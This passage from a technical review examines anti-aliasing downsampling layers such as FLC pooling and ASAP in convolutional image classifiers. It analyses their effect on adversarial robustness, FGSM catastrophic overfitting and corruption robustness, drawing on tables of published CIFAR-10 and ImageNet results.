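When the small map has an even size, the cropped central block contains only one of the two coefficients at exactly the new limit, which leaves an imaginary part in the output. Setting that coefficient to zero restores the exact guarantee but loses a little more detail, so Zhendong Zhang kept the coefficient and ignored the imaginary part. Grabinski and colleagues' crop also keeps it, so their layer handles every frequency correctly except that one.

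### Little robustness without adversarial training

Grabinski and colleagues first trained PreAct-ResNet-18 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images:

| Test | Ordinary | FLC pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.08% | 94.66% |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 34.08% | 34.65% |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ 1/255 | 7.15% | 10.00% |
| PGD, $L_2$ 0.5 | 6.68% | 11.27% |
| Common corruptions | 74.38% | 74.70% |

They call the gains marginal. Even at an eighth of the usual $L_\infty$ budget, PGD reduced the accuracy of the network with FLC pooling to no better than chance on ten classes. The $L_2$ gain is somewhat larger, as the norm argument would suggest, though one pair of networks is not much evidence. They conclude that removing aliasing is not enough by itself and has to be combined with adversarial training.

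Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's anti-aliased ResNet-50 did far better, with 61.67% accuracy under PGD at twice that $L_\infty$ budget, even though its short blurs remove less of the aliasing caused by subsampling. The networks and training differed, and FLC pooling does not address the high frequencies that ReLU creates. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the ResNet-50's gain came from something other than reduced subsampling aliasing, such as the additional blurring or the modified activation.

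With FLC pooling, the network's consistency under shifts was 94.46%, compared with 86.48% for ordinary downsampling, 86.19% for blur pooling and 91.47% for the adaptive blur of Zou and colleagues. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that blur pooling did poorly because it suits larger images. That is doubtful, since Richard Zhang found that it helped on CIFAR-10, and F-pooling was no better than blur pooling on CIFAR-100 with zero padding. Despite its gain in shift consistency, the network with FLC pooling remained almost defenceless against added noise.

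### FGSM training on CIFAR-10

The main experiments use FGSM adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The training attack takes one step of 10/255 and then clips the result to the budget, as Grabinski and colleagues explain in the paper's supplement. They trained PreAct-ResNet-18 for 300 epochs and the wider WideResNet-28-10 for 200. The test attacks were FGSM, PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, and AutoAttack. These are the results for PreAct-ResNet-18, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 except in the last column:

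| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, $L_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% | 3.76% | 17.44% |
| Blur pooling | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% | 1.96% |
| Adaptive blur | 90.35% | 77.39% | 0.23% | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 64.16% | 12.13% | 5.92% | 19.65% |
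| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% | 55.58% |

FLC pooling has the lowest accuracy under FGSM and by far the highest under every stronger attack. Its accuracy still drops 20 points between FGSM and PGD, so a single gradient step misses many perturbations that work. But AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, lowers accuracy by less than two more points. The 36.69% accuracy is therefore unlikely to result from gradient masking.

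The results for WideResNet-28-10 are similar, except that early stopping works much better:

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.67% | 83.64% | 1.64% | 0.09% |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 82.29% | 56.36% | 31.26% | 28.54% |
| Blur pooling | 91.40% | 89.44% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
| Adaptive blur | 91.10% | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wavelet pooling | 92.19% | 90.85% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
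| FLC pooling | 84.93% | 53.81% | 39.48% | 38.37% |

A collapsed network is still more robust than one trained without attacks. When Grabinski and colleagues cut the AutoAttack budget to 1/255, the ordinary PreAct-ResNet-18 still classified 53.10% of images correctly, compared with 80.63% for FLC pooling. Their figure for wavelet pooling at this budget is 10.08% in both networks, which is probably a mistake. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $L_\infty$ change of 1/255 has an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.22. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 could use any such change, so the $L_2$ attack should lower accuracy at least as much, yet the smaller wavelet network still classified 19.65% of images correctly under it.

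The tables give one figure per network, without repeat runs. Repeat runs matter because the collapse does not always happen. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023), Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper found that the ordinary PreAct-ResNet-18 stayed stable over three runs with very similar settings. Grabinski's dissertation describes the benefit more cautiously, as a reduced risk of catastrophic overfitting.

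### Adding the discarded frequencies back

If aliasing caused the collapse, the failure of blur pooling would mean that even weakened aliasing is enough to trigger it. An experiment in the supplement makes this hard to believe. To test whether FLC pooling discards too much information, Grabinski and colleagues added a second path around it. In one version, the path subsampled the high frequencies with a stride of two and added the result to the output of FLC pooling, so everything it contributed was aliased. In another version, the path added the ordinary subsampled map.

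| Method | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 38.41% |
| With subsampled high frequencies | 85.38% | 38.02% |
| With the ordinary subsampled map | 85.37% | 38.30% |

Neither version collapsed, even though both let aliasing back in. Low and high frequencies together make up the whole signal, so if the high-frequency path is added at equal strength, the result is identical to plain subsampling. The model became very slightly larger, so the extra path may have had learned weights that changed its strength. The supplement uses the experiment only to justify keeping the simpler layer, but the result also weakens the case that training was stable because aliasing was absent.

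### CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and ImageNet

Grabinski and colleagues report that none of the networks collapsed on CIFAR-100, which makes this dataset a better test of whether FLC pooling improves robustness beyond keeping training stable. They explain that collapse comes later on this harder task. A lower learning rate may also have helped prevent collapse, since the maximum was 0.01 here and 0.2 for the same network on CIFAR-10.

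| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, $L_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.92% | 15.41% | 11.13% | 25.67% |
| Blur pooling | 52.68% | 16.81% | 12.43% | 26.79% |
| Adaptive blur | 52.08% | 18.68% | 6.05% | 11.32% |
| Wavelet pooling | 55.08% | 18.36% | 13.76% | 27.51% |
| FLC pooling | 54.66% | 19.83% | 15.40% | 26.30% |

FLC pooling raised accuracy under the $L_\infty$ AutoAttack by 4.3 points and clean accuracy by 2.7. Wavelet pooling achieved more than half of that robustness gain and was slightly better than FLC pooling on clean images and under the $L_2$ attack. So the choice of pooling layer matters much less when training stays stable. Something went wrong with the adaptive blur, however. Its accuracy under single-step FGSM was only 9.77%, about half its accuracy under 50-step PGD, which should be the stronger attack. Either its gradients were misleading or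 one of the figures is wrong.

CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more images. Under PGD, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 1.31%, compared with 27.55% with early stopping and 36.28% with FLC pooling. The AutoAttack results are implausible because the FLC network kept 49.61% accuracy, well above its accuracy under PGD and even above its 38.39% under FGSM. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack is tuned for the CIFAR datasets and weaker elsewhere. But its strongest components are versions of PGD, so it should be at least as strong as FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. A mismatch in the test set-up, for instance in how the pixel values were scaled, seems more likely. The FLC network's true robust accuracy can't be higher than the 36.28% measured under PGD.

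On ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling at a budget of 4/255 and compared it with published networks of the same design:

| Network | Training attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLC pooling | FGSM | 63.52% | 27.29% |
| *Fast is better than free* | FGSM | 55.62% | 26.24% |
| Robustness library | Multi-step | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| Salman and colleagues | Multi-step | 64.02% | 34.96% |

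In the original table, the robust accuracies are labelled AutoAttack in the caption but PGD in the column heading. If the FLC figure comes from PGD and the published ones from AutoAttack, the one-point lead over *Fast is better than free* could disappear. The eight-point lead in clean accuracy does not depend on which attack was used. But the comparison lacks a network with ordinary strides trained on the same schedule, so the lead may come from the schedule instead of the pooling.

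### Attacks from outside the network

PGD and most of AutoAttack follow gradients, as FGSM does, so Grabinski and colleagues also tried attacks that don't use the gradients of the network under test. Perturbations made for the collapsed PreAct-ResNet-18 cut that network's own accuracy to zero, but lowered the FLC network's accuracy only from 84.81% to 83.64%. Perturbations made for the early-stopped network lowered the FLC network's accuracy to 80.49%, and lowered the wider FLC network's accuracy more, from 84.93% to 72.56%. Transferred perturbations are usually much weaker than those made for the network under test, so these figures mainly rule out crude gradient masking.

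They also ran Square Attack separately, at a budget of only 1/255. The FLC network scored 81.40%, slightly more than the 81.24% of an adversarially trained PreAct-ResNet-18 from RobustBench. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, however, RobustBench lists the PreAct-ResNet-18 at 56.66%, 20 points more than the FLC network. Even the collapsed network scored 78.04% on the small-budget test, so that test is too easy to separate strong defences from weak ones.

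Averaged over 100 images, AutoAttack's perturbations against the collapsed network contain fine, high-frequency patterns, while those against the FLC network change the image on a larger scale. An attacker can therefore still do a lot of damage with frequencies that FLC pooling is designed to keep.

### Training time and multi-step training

The case for FLC pooling rests partly on speed. Grabinski and colleagues timed several methods for PreAct-ResNet-18 on one processor:

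| Training | Seconds per epoch | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 14.6 | 95.08% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, early stopping | 27.3 | 82.88% | 11.82% |
| FGSM, FLC pooling | 34.5 | 84.81% | 38.41% |
| PGD | 115.4 | 83.11% | 40.35% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 179.4 | 82.61% | 49.43% |
| TRADES | 219.4 | 81.49% | 46.91% |

Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the network's weights as well as the images, and TRADES adds a loss term that balances clean and robust accuracy.

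The original table labels its robust accuracies as AutoAttack results, but two of them, 11.82% and 38.41%, are the PGD figures from the main experiment, where AutoAttack gave 3.76% and 36.69%. The other rows are probably PGD results too, so the comparison between methods may still hold.

FLC pooling made FGSM training 26% slower, but an epoch still took less than a third as long as with PGD training. The combination came within two points of PGD training in robust accuracy and was slightly more accurate on clean images. The strongest method in the table, adversarial weight perturbation, was 11 points more robust but took five times as long. Grabinski and colleagues report that on ImageNet an epoch of FGSM training took an hour and seven minutes with either kind of downsampling, probably because other steps, such as loading the images, limited the speed.

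Some competing methods may have been at a disadvantage. MART, another multi-step method, reached only 55.49% clean and 8.63% robust accuracy in this comparison, which looks like a failed run. Grabinski and colleagues trained all the methods themselves and warn that different settings may explain differences from published results.

### Compared with other robust networks

Published results show that FGSM training can do better than this without changing the downsampling. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All figures except those for FLC pooling come from RobustBench.

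| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet-18, FGSM with FLC pooling | 84.81% | 36.69% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, *Fast is better than free* | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* | 79.84% | 43.93% |
| Best ResNet-18 without extra images | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| Best PreAct-ResNet-18, with 100 million synthetic images | 87.35% | 58.63% |
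| Best network of any kind, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network from *Fast is better than free* has the same design as the FLC network and also trains with a single-step attack, but it is 6.5 points more robust. The early-stopped network in the 2022 experiments, which scored 3.76%, therefore poorly represents what ordinary downsampling can achieve. It had probably begun to collapse before training stopped. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* avoids the collapse with a penalty that keeps the loss gradient consistent near each image, and gains slightly more robustness but loses some clean accuracy.

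Bunzel (2026) surveys the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models in *VanillaBench* and names a network with an added layer called MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that layer reduces the accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the network second. Either way, the leading networks are about twice as robust as the one with FLC pooling. They are also far larger and use far more training data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the pooling layer. The survey's 98 CIFAR-10 models average 53.44%.

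Adversarial training still lowered the clean accuracy of the network with FLC pooling by almost ten points, from 94.66% to 84.81%. Bunzel compares robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design and finds an average gap in clean accuracy of 7.6 points.

The 37-point gain from FLC pooling on CIFAR-10 thus comes from comparing a stable run with an ordinary training run that collapsed. Where ordinary training also stayed stable, the gain was 4.3 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 points under PGD in the repeat runs on CIFAR-10. Grabinski and colleagues expect robustness to rise further with more training data, but they did not test FLC pooling with the extra images or stronger training methods used to achieve the best scores.

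## Reducing ringing and preserving detail when frequencies are cut

FLC pooling cuts frequencies abruptly, which leaves ripples, known as ringing, beside sharp edges. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023), Grabinski and colleagues proposed a gentler version called ASAP, short for aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling. Its gains over FLC pooling are mostly small. The paper also repeated FGSM training with several random seeds, and those runs weaken the claim that cutting frequencies prevents catastrophic overfitting.

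### Why a sharp cut produces ripples

An edge between a dark and a bright region contains waves of many frequencies, which cancel each other's ripples to leave flat brightness on both sides. If a filter removes the highest frequencies, the remaining waves no longer cancel fully, and ripples appear beside the edge. This is called the Gibbs phenomenon. Keeping more frequencies makes the ripples narrower, but for a perfectly sharp edge the largest overshoot remains about 9% of the jump in brightness.

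Grabinski attributes the ripples to the sinc kernel that FLC pooling implicitly applies. As the kernel moves toward an edge, its positive and negative weights alternately begin to overlap the bright region, so the output rises above and falls below the correct value.

Take a signal of eight ones followed by eight zeros that wraps around at the ends. Besides its average, it contains waves of frequency 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. FLC pooling keeps the first two waves and removes the others. The table shows the result of halving the signal with four methods:

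| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Plain striding | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| [1, 2, 1]/4 blur | 0.75, 1, 1, 1, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 |
| FLC pooling | 0.75, 1.08, 0.94, 1.08, 0.25, −0.08, 0.06, −0.08 |
| ASAP | 0.71, 1.05, 0.97, 1.00, 0.29, −0.05, 0.03, 0.00 |

The ripples are not aliasing, because no high frequency has folded onto a low one. They could still affect a network that uses ReLU. ReLU would set the −0.08s to zero but keep the 0.06, leaving a weak response where the original signal was zero.

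Grabinski and colleagues show ringing in a photograph of a zebra, where faint copies of the head's outline appear after two rounds of FLC pooling. In a simple drawing of a heart, ripples surround the shape after four rounds.

### How ASAP tapers the cut

ASAP multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window, a standard bell-shaped curve, before it discards the high frequencies. In one dimension the window is

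$$H(n) = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right), \qquad 0 \le n \le N, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{25}{46},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $n$ counts along the rearranged spectrum, with the zero frequency at $N/2$. For images, the layer multiplies a vertical and a horizontal window together. The remaining steps are those of FLC pooling.

For a wave of frequency $f$, the weight is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\cos 2\pi f$, which equals 1 at zero frequency, 0.87 at 1/8 and 0.54 at the new limit of 1/4. Because the window spans the whole original spectrum, the weights drop abruptly from 0.54 to zero at the crop. The taper almost halves this step but doesn't remove it, so the ASAP output above still overshoots by 5%, compared with 8% for FLC pooling. A window fitted to the kept band alone would fall to 0.09 at the limit and suppress ringing much better, but it would also blur more.

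Multiplying a spectrum by ASAP's window, $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\cos 2\pi f$, is the same as convolving the signal with three weights, 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, although Grabinski and colleagues describe the window as infinite in the spatial domain. ASAP thus amounts to a short blur, with weights close to the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 of Zhang's three-wide blur, followed by FLC pooling. Both layers remove the same frequencies, so any advantage of ASAP over FLC pooling must come from weaker ripples or from the extra blurring of frequencies below the limit, and not from less aliasing.

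The paper's second modification is meant to stop images from shifting when they are transformed repeatedly. After several rounds of downsampling with the window, the heart in the drawing had moved slightly to the right. Grabinski and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in the software, which transforms an image along one axis and then the other. They alternate the order by transposing the image before every other transform, which keeps the heart centred. Their explanation is doubtful, because the order of the axes makes no difference in exact arithmetic and rounding errors are normally far too small to move an image visibly. The first version of the paper tests the fix only on the drawing, so its effect on accuracy is unclear.

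They also measured how much each method changed the power spectra of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The average difference was 185 for ASAP, 240 for FLC pooling, 233 for striding and 174 for max pooling. But the standard deviations ranged from about 18,000 to 30,000, so these averages don't show that any method preserves the spectrum better than another.

### Robustness without adversarial training

The figures here come from the paper's first version, published in July 2023. In that version, FLC pooling produced nearly all of the improvement in robustness to common corruptions, although the abstract presented this robustness as something ASAP provided and FLC pooling lacked. When Grabinski and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, they credited both methods with the gain. They also described clean accuracy as similar to that of ordinary networks, whereas the first abstract had said that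 ASAP's could be higher.

The ImageNet results come from one trained network of each kind, attacked with an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255. APGD is a multi-step attack that adjusts its step size, and AutoAttack uses versions of it. The table shows three of the five designs.

| Network | Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | APGD | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 75.85% | 36.00% | 0.07% | 40.80% |
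| | FLC pooling | 77.13% | 59.05% | 0.53% | 50.51% |
| | ASAP | 77.12% | 57.72% | 0.67% | 50.76% |
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 77.25% | 38.66% | 0.04% | 46.09% |
| | FLC pooling | 78.16% | 58.49% | 1.26% | 52.91% |
| | ASAP | 78.11% | 59.56% | 1.32% | 53.13% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Ordinary | 71.36% | 14.29% | 0.00% | 34.13% |
| | FLC pooling | 66.81% | 25.21% | 0.26% | 34.70% |
| | ASAP | 66.83% | 25.58% | 0.29% | 35.10% |

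ASAP raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 22 points under FGSM but only 0.6 points under APGD. With a perturbation budget one-eighth of that common on CIFAR-10, APGD still fooled the network on more than 99% of images. No network in the experiment exceeded 1.32% accuracy under this attack. ASAP and FLC pooling thus made a single gradient step less effective but left the networks vulnerable to APGD on almost all images.

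The ten-point gain on corrupted images is much more useful, though its cause is uncertain. The ordinary networks came pretrained with PyTorch, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the others using the procedures recommended for each design, so small differences in training may account for part of the gain. MobileNet-v2's clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points with either new pooling method, which also suggests that the comparison is not perfectly matched. Training the ordinary networks in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from the pooling method.

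The CIFAR-10 experiment did this, with the same training settings and five random seeds for every version. These are the average accuracies:

| Network | Test | Ordinary | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | APGD | 72.49% | 74.17% | 75.06% |
| | Corruptions | 76.93% | 78.59% | 78.68% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | APGD | 69.36% | 66.30% | 71.24% |
| | Corruptions | 77.08% | 79.33% | 79.90% |
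| PreAct-ResNet-18 | APGD | 68.75% | 65.95% | 67.98% |
| | Corruptions | 75.67% | 78.34% | 78.91% |
| MobileNet-v2 | APGD | 75.55% | 77.65% | 78.24% |
| | Corruptions | 71.33% | 71.43% | 71.57% |

With matched training, ASAP's gain on corrupted images was between 0.2 and 3.2 points. Its lead over FLC pooling was at most 0.6 points, but ASAP was ahead in all four designs here and in all five on ImageNet, so a small benefit from the taper is plausible.

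The results under attack are mixed. Neither method improved PreAct-ResNet-18, and ASAP also lowered its accuracy under FGSM from 79.74% to 77.88%. FLC pooling lowered accuracy under APGD by about three points in two of the four designs. If aliasing in downsampling were a major source of vulnerability, removing it should have helped more consistently.

The high accuracies under APGD call for caution. In the 2022 experiments, PGD with a budget of 1/255 cut the accuracy of an ordinary PreAct-ResNet-18 to 7.15%, but here the same design kept 68.75%. The paper does not state the budget for this test, which was probably much smaller than 1/255. The networks were also trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1 and can make gradient-based attacks less effective.

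### Repeated runs of FGSM training

For the adversarial training experiment, Grabinski and colleagues trained three designs on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, using three random seeds for each version. The table gives the mean accuracy under PGD at the same budget, with the standard deviation:

| Network | Ordinary | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14% ± 14.88 | 32.23% ± 0.68 | 32.65% ± 0.59 |
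| WideResNet-50-2 | 23.36% ± 16.35 | 29.69% ± 11.81 | 37.62% ± 0.24 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.52% ± 0.35 | 33.15% ± 0.19 | 33.20% ± 0.14 |

The last row includes the stable runs of the ordinary PreAct-ResNet-18 mentioned earlier. FLC pooling improved on those runs by only 0.6 points, while the FLC network scored five points lower than it did in 2022, so details of training and testing matter far more here than the choice of pooling.

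The paper does not list individual runs, but the large standard deviations suggest that one run in each group of three did much worse than the other two. The published mean and spread for the ordinary ResNet-18 would result from two runs at about 31.7% and one near zero, and those for the ordinary WideResNet from two at about 34.9% and one near zero. The results for the FLC version of the WideResNet fit two runs at 38% and one at 13%, so one run probably lost most of its robustness despite alias-free subsampling.

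On this reading, collapses occurred in two of the nine ordinary runs, one of the nine with FLC pooling, and none of the nine with ASAP. These counts are too small to rank the methods, because if the three collapses were spread at random among the 27 runs, there would be about a 28% chance that none occurred with ASAP. ASAP's eight-point lead over FLC pooling in the WideResNet also comes from the one collapsed FLC run, since the other two would have been about as robust as the ASAP runs.

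Cutting frequencies may lower the risk of collapse, but it apparently does not prevent it, and seven of the nine runs with ordinary downsampling seem to have stayed stable anyway. The benefit in stable runs is modest. Clean accuracy in PreAct-ResNet-18 rose by about two points with either method, alongside the small gain in robustness. The robustness figures may also be too high, because the ordinary PreAct-ResNet-18 scored slightly lower under single-step FGSM (31.74%) than under PGD, which should be the stronger attack.

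### Why filtering helps more against random noise

Low-pass downsampling improved accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images by up to ten points but barely helped against APGD. This is partly because random noise spreads over all frequencies, whereas an attacker can concentrate a perturbation in those the filter lets through.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, prove how strongly a filter weakens random noise. Let $K$ be the filter, $\hat K(\omega)$ its response at frequency $\omega$, and $\eta$ Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ at each of the $HW$ pixels. The share of noise energy that gets through is the average squared response:

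$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|K*\eta\|^2}{\sigma^2 HW} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_\omega |\hat K(\omega)|^2.$$

If the response falls off quickly enough with frequency, and does so sooner for wider kernels, this share is at most $C/k^2$ for a kernel $k$ pixels wide, where $C$ is a constant. Doubling the width cuts the noise energy to about a quarter. A second theorem similarly limits the noise energy per output pixel to at most $C'/s^2$ when downsampling by a factor $s$ after a suitable low-pass filter. For example, shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels across leaves about 34% of the noise energy in each pixel.

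An attacker who chooses the perturbation $\delta$ faces a different limit, the largest squared response:

$$\max_{\delta \ne 0} \frac{\|K*\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2} = \max_\omega |\hat K(\omega)|^2.$$

The ideal filter for halving an image's width and height keeps a quarter of the frequency plane, so its average gain across frequencies is 1/4, but its maximum gain is 1. Widening the kernel cannot bring the maximum below 1, because any filter whose weights add up to one passes a uniform change in brightness at full strength.

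Plain striding leaves the noise in each remaining pixel at its full variance because it folds together noise from all four quarters of the frequency plane. Removing aliasing therefore helps against random noise, but it takes away only some of the patterns an attacker can use.

The third theorem compares pooling methods. For a window of $k$ values, average pooling cuts the noise variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/k$. Max pooling tends to select values that noise has raised, so its output is biased upwards. Its mean squared error is at most $\sigma^2(2\log(2k)+2)$, which grows slowly with $k$. Kim and colleagues also show that a perturbation with $L_2$ norm $r$ can change an average by at most $r/\sqrt{k}$, compared with $r$ for a maximum.

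Average pooling is therefore safer against an $L_2$ attacker too, but by less than it may appear. Random noise on $k$ values has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ and typically moves their average by $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. An attacker with the same norm can raise all the values equally and move the average by $\sigma$, which is twice the typical effect of the noise in a two-by-two window. An $L_\infty$ attacker can shift either kind of output by the full budget.

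The gap grows much wider over a whole network. As a simple guide, an attacker who matches the perturbation to the weights of a linear classifier with $d$ inputs changes its score about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as random noise of the same norm. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the factor is about 388. A filter that halves the effect of random noise does little to close a gap that size.

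Kim and colleagues' experiments support the noise theory, though some more clearly than others. They added Gaussian noise to ImageNet images and measured how the accuracy rankings of 1,174 pretrained models changed. A transformer with 32-pixel patches rose 506 places, compared with 375 for a similar one with 16-pixel patches. But the model with larger patches had started much lower and was still less accurate under noise, at 58.4% against 62.2%. In a more controlled test, they changed only the first pooling layer of ResNet-50 and trained it on five smaller datasets. Accuracy on noisy test images was 0.7 to 15.8 points higher with average pooling than with max pooling.

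These theorems probably explain only part of ASAP's gain on corrupted images, because the corruptions also include fog and contrast changes, which lie mostly in the low frequencies that a filter preserves.

### Moving detail instead of discarding it

Every low-pass method loses some detail. This seems to matter little for classifying CIFAR-10 images, since adding the discarded frequencies back to an FLC network raised its clean accuracy by only about 0.6 points. It matters more in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel and has to locate the boundaries between objects.

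Chen and colleagues therefore propose spatial frequency modulation, which stretches detailed regions before subsampling and reverses the stretching afterwards. Stretching a region by sampling it $A$ times as densely divides its frequencies by $A$. A wave of frequency 3/8 would alias when the map's resolution is halved, but stretching it by a factor of 1.5 lowers its frequency to the limit of 1/4.

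The map keeps its size, so extra samples in one region must come from another. Suppose half of a one-dimensional map needs stretching by 1.5. It then takes three quarters of the samples and leaves one quarter for the other half, where all frequencies double. To avoid aliasing, that other half must originally contain no frequencies above 1/8. The method therefore works best when detail is confined to small areas, as in a street scene with a smooth road and sky.

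A small added network chooses the sampling points in three steps:

1. It compares each value with its neighbours and also looks at the wider surroundings, producing a map of where detail is likely.
2. It pulls the sampling grid towards the areas that score highly.
3. It reads the feature map at the new points, interpolating between existing values.

Its training uses two loss terms. One penalizes the mean power at frequencies above the new limit after resampling, and the other encourages dense sampling along the true boundaries between labelled regions. Near the end of the segmentation network, another module maps the result back to a regular grid. It connects the irregularly spaced points into triangles, interpolates within each one, and then refines the labels using nearby pixels.

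Chen and colleagues use their aliasing ratio to check whether a feature map is ready for subsampling. They describe it as a ratio of powers, but their formula adds up magnitudes:

$$\text{Aliasing ratio} = \frac{\sum_{(k,l)\in\mathcal H}|F(k,l)|}{\sum_{k,l} |F(k,l)|}.$$

Here $F$ is the Fourier transform of the map, and $\mathcal H$ contains all frequencies above 1/4 in either direction. The choice between magnitude and power matters for weak detail. If a map contains a low-frequency wave and a high-frequency wave with a tenth of its amplitude, the ratio is 9% by magnitude but only 1% by power. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, resampling greatly reduced the power above the limit, and the restored maps kept more fine detail than maps enlarged in the usual way.

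The method also improved segmentation accuracy, which is usually measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over all classes. On ADE20K, a varied collection of scenes, this score rose by 1.5 points for one strong transformer-based system and by 1.4 for a convolutional one. This suggests that some of the detail lost in ordinary downsampling is useful, though the refinement module may account for part of the gain, since it improves the labels by a separate mechanism.

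Chen and colleagues also report better robustness to adversarial attacks. The method cannot achieve this by filtering out the perturbation, because a fine adversarial pattern survives the resampling along with real detail. The pattern may even be sampled more densely, because its values differ from their neighbours. An attacker might also add texture to a smooth area to draw samples away from an object. The most informative test would be an attack designed to manipulate the sampling grid as well as the labels.

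## Whether aliasing causes catastrophic overfitting

Grabinski and colleagues suggested that aliasing might cause catastrophic overfitting, since measured aliasing jumps when robustness collapses and FLC pooling kept FGSM training stable at a budget of 8/255. Later experiments support the weaker claim that high-frequency detail can contribute to the collapse. Networks with FLC pooling still collapse at 16/255, and several training methods prevent the collapse without changing the pooling.

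### How aliasing could cause the collapse

The perturbation that FGSM adds depends on the network's gradient, so it changes as the network trains. The attack could start to produce a fine pattern related to the correct class. Natural images have little power at high frequencies, so the pattern would be easy to detect, and a stride of two would fold it onto low frequencies, where later layers could treat it as coarse structure. The network could then classify FGSM images correctly by recognising the attack, without becoming robust to other perturbations. This would explain why accuracy against FGSM sometimes exceeds clean accuracy after a collapse.

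If catastrophic overfitting requires aliasing, removing the aliasing should prevent it at every perturbation budget. But a network might overfit this way without aliasing, because early layers could detect the fine pattern before the first stride, and their activations could turn it into a smooth signal that passes through any low-pass filter.

### Causing a collapse by changing the data

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, deliberately caused the collapse at budgets where it does not normally happen. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image $x$, with a different pattern for each class $y$:

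$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

Each value of $v(y)$ is 1 or −1, so $\beta$ is the strength of the pattern. The patterns are low-frequency waves with each value replaced by its sign, which creates sharp edges that add a little high-frequency content.

FGSM training of PreAct-ResNet-18 on the original images is stable at budgets $\varepsilon$ of 4/255 and 6/255. With the added patterns, the outcome depended on $\beta$:

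- When $\beta$ was well below $\varepsilon$, the network ignored the patterns and was about as robust as before.
- When $\beta$ was well above $\varepsilon$, the network could classify robustly from the patterns alone.
- When $\beta$ was close to $\varepsilon$, accuracy against PGD fell to zero.

A two-class example with an $L_2$ budget helps explain the dangerous middle range. Let the patterns be $u$ and $-u$, where $u$ has length one, and let $y$ be 1 or −1. Suppose the original image overlaps with the pattern by at most $\gamma$, so that $|u^\top x| \le \gamma$. A linear classifier that looks only at the pattern then has a margin of

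$$y\,u^\top \tilde{x} = \beta + y\,u^\top x \ge \beta - \gamma.$$

A classifier that uses only the pattern, whose strength is $\beta$, is guaranteed to classify every clean image correctly if $\beta > \gamma$, but to resist an attack only if $\beta \ge \varepsilon + \gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 6$, a pattern of strength between 2 and 8 is enough for clean images but not for attacked ones. To be robust, the classifier must also use the image itself, which is harder to learn.

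Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which information the networks used by showing them images with the patterns of other classes. A network trained without attacks followed the patterns, while one trained with PGD combined them with the rest of the image. FGSM training began like PGD training, but after the collapse, around epoch 8, the network relied on the patterns alone. They therefore describe the collapse as a shortcut. Once FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, the network can drop the complex features that robustness requires and still do well in training.

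They also removed from each image everything that overlapped with the patterns, which makes $\gamma$ zero. After that, no combination of $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ they tried caused a collapse. This is good evidence that the interaction between easy and difficult features matters, at least in the modified data. They reproduced the induced collapse on four other datasets, in a WideResNet, with random patterns, and under an $L_2$ budget of 1.5 (but not 1).

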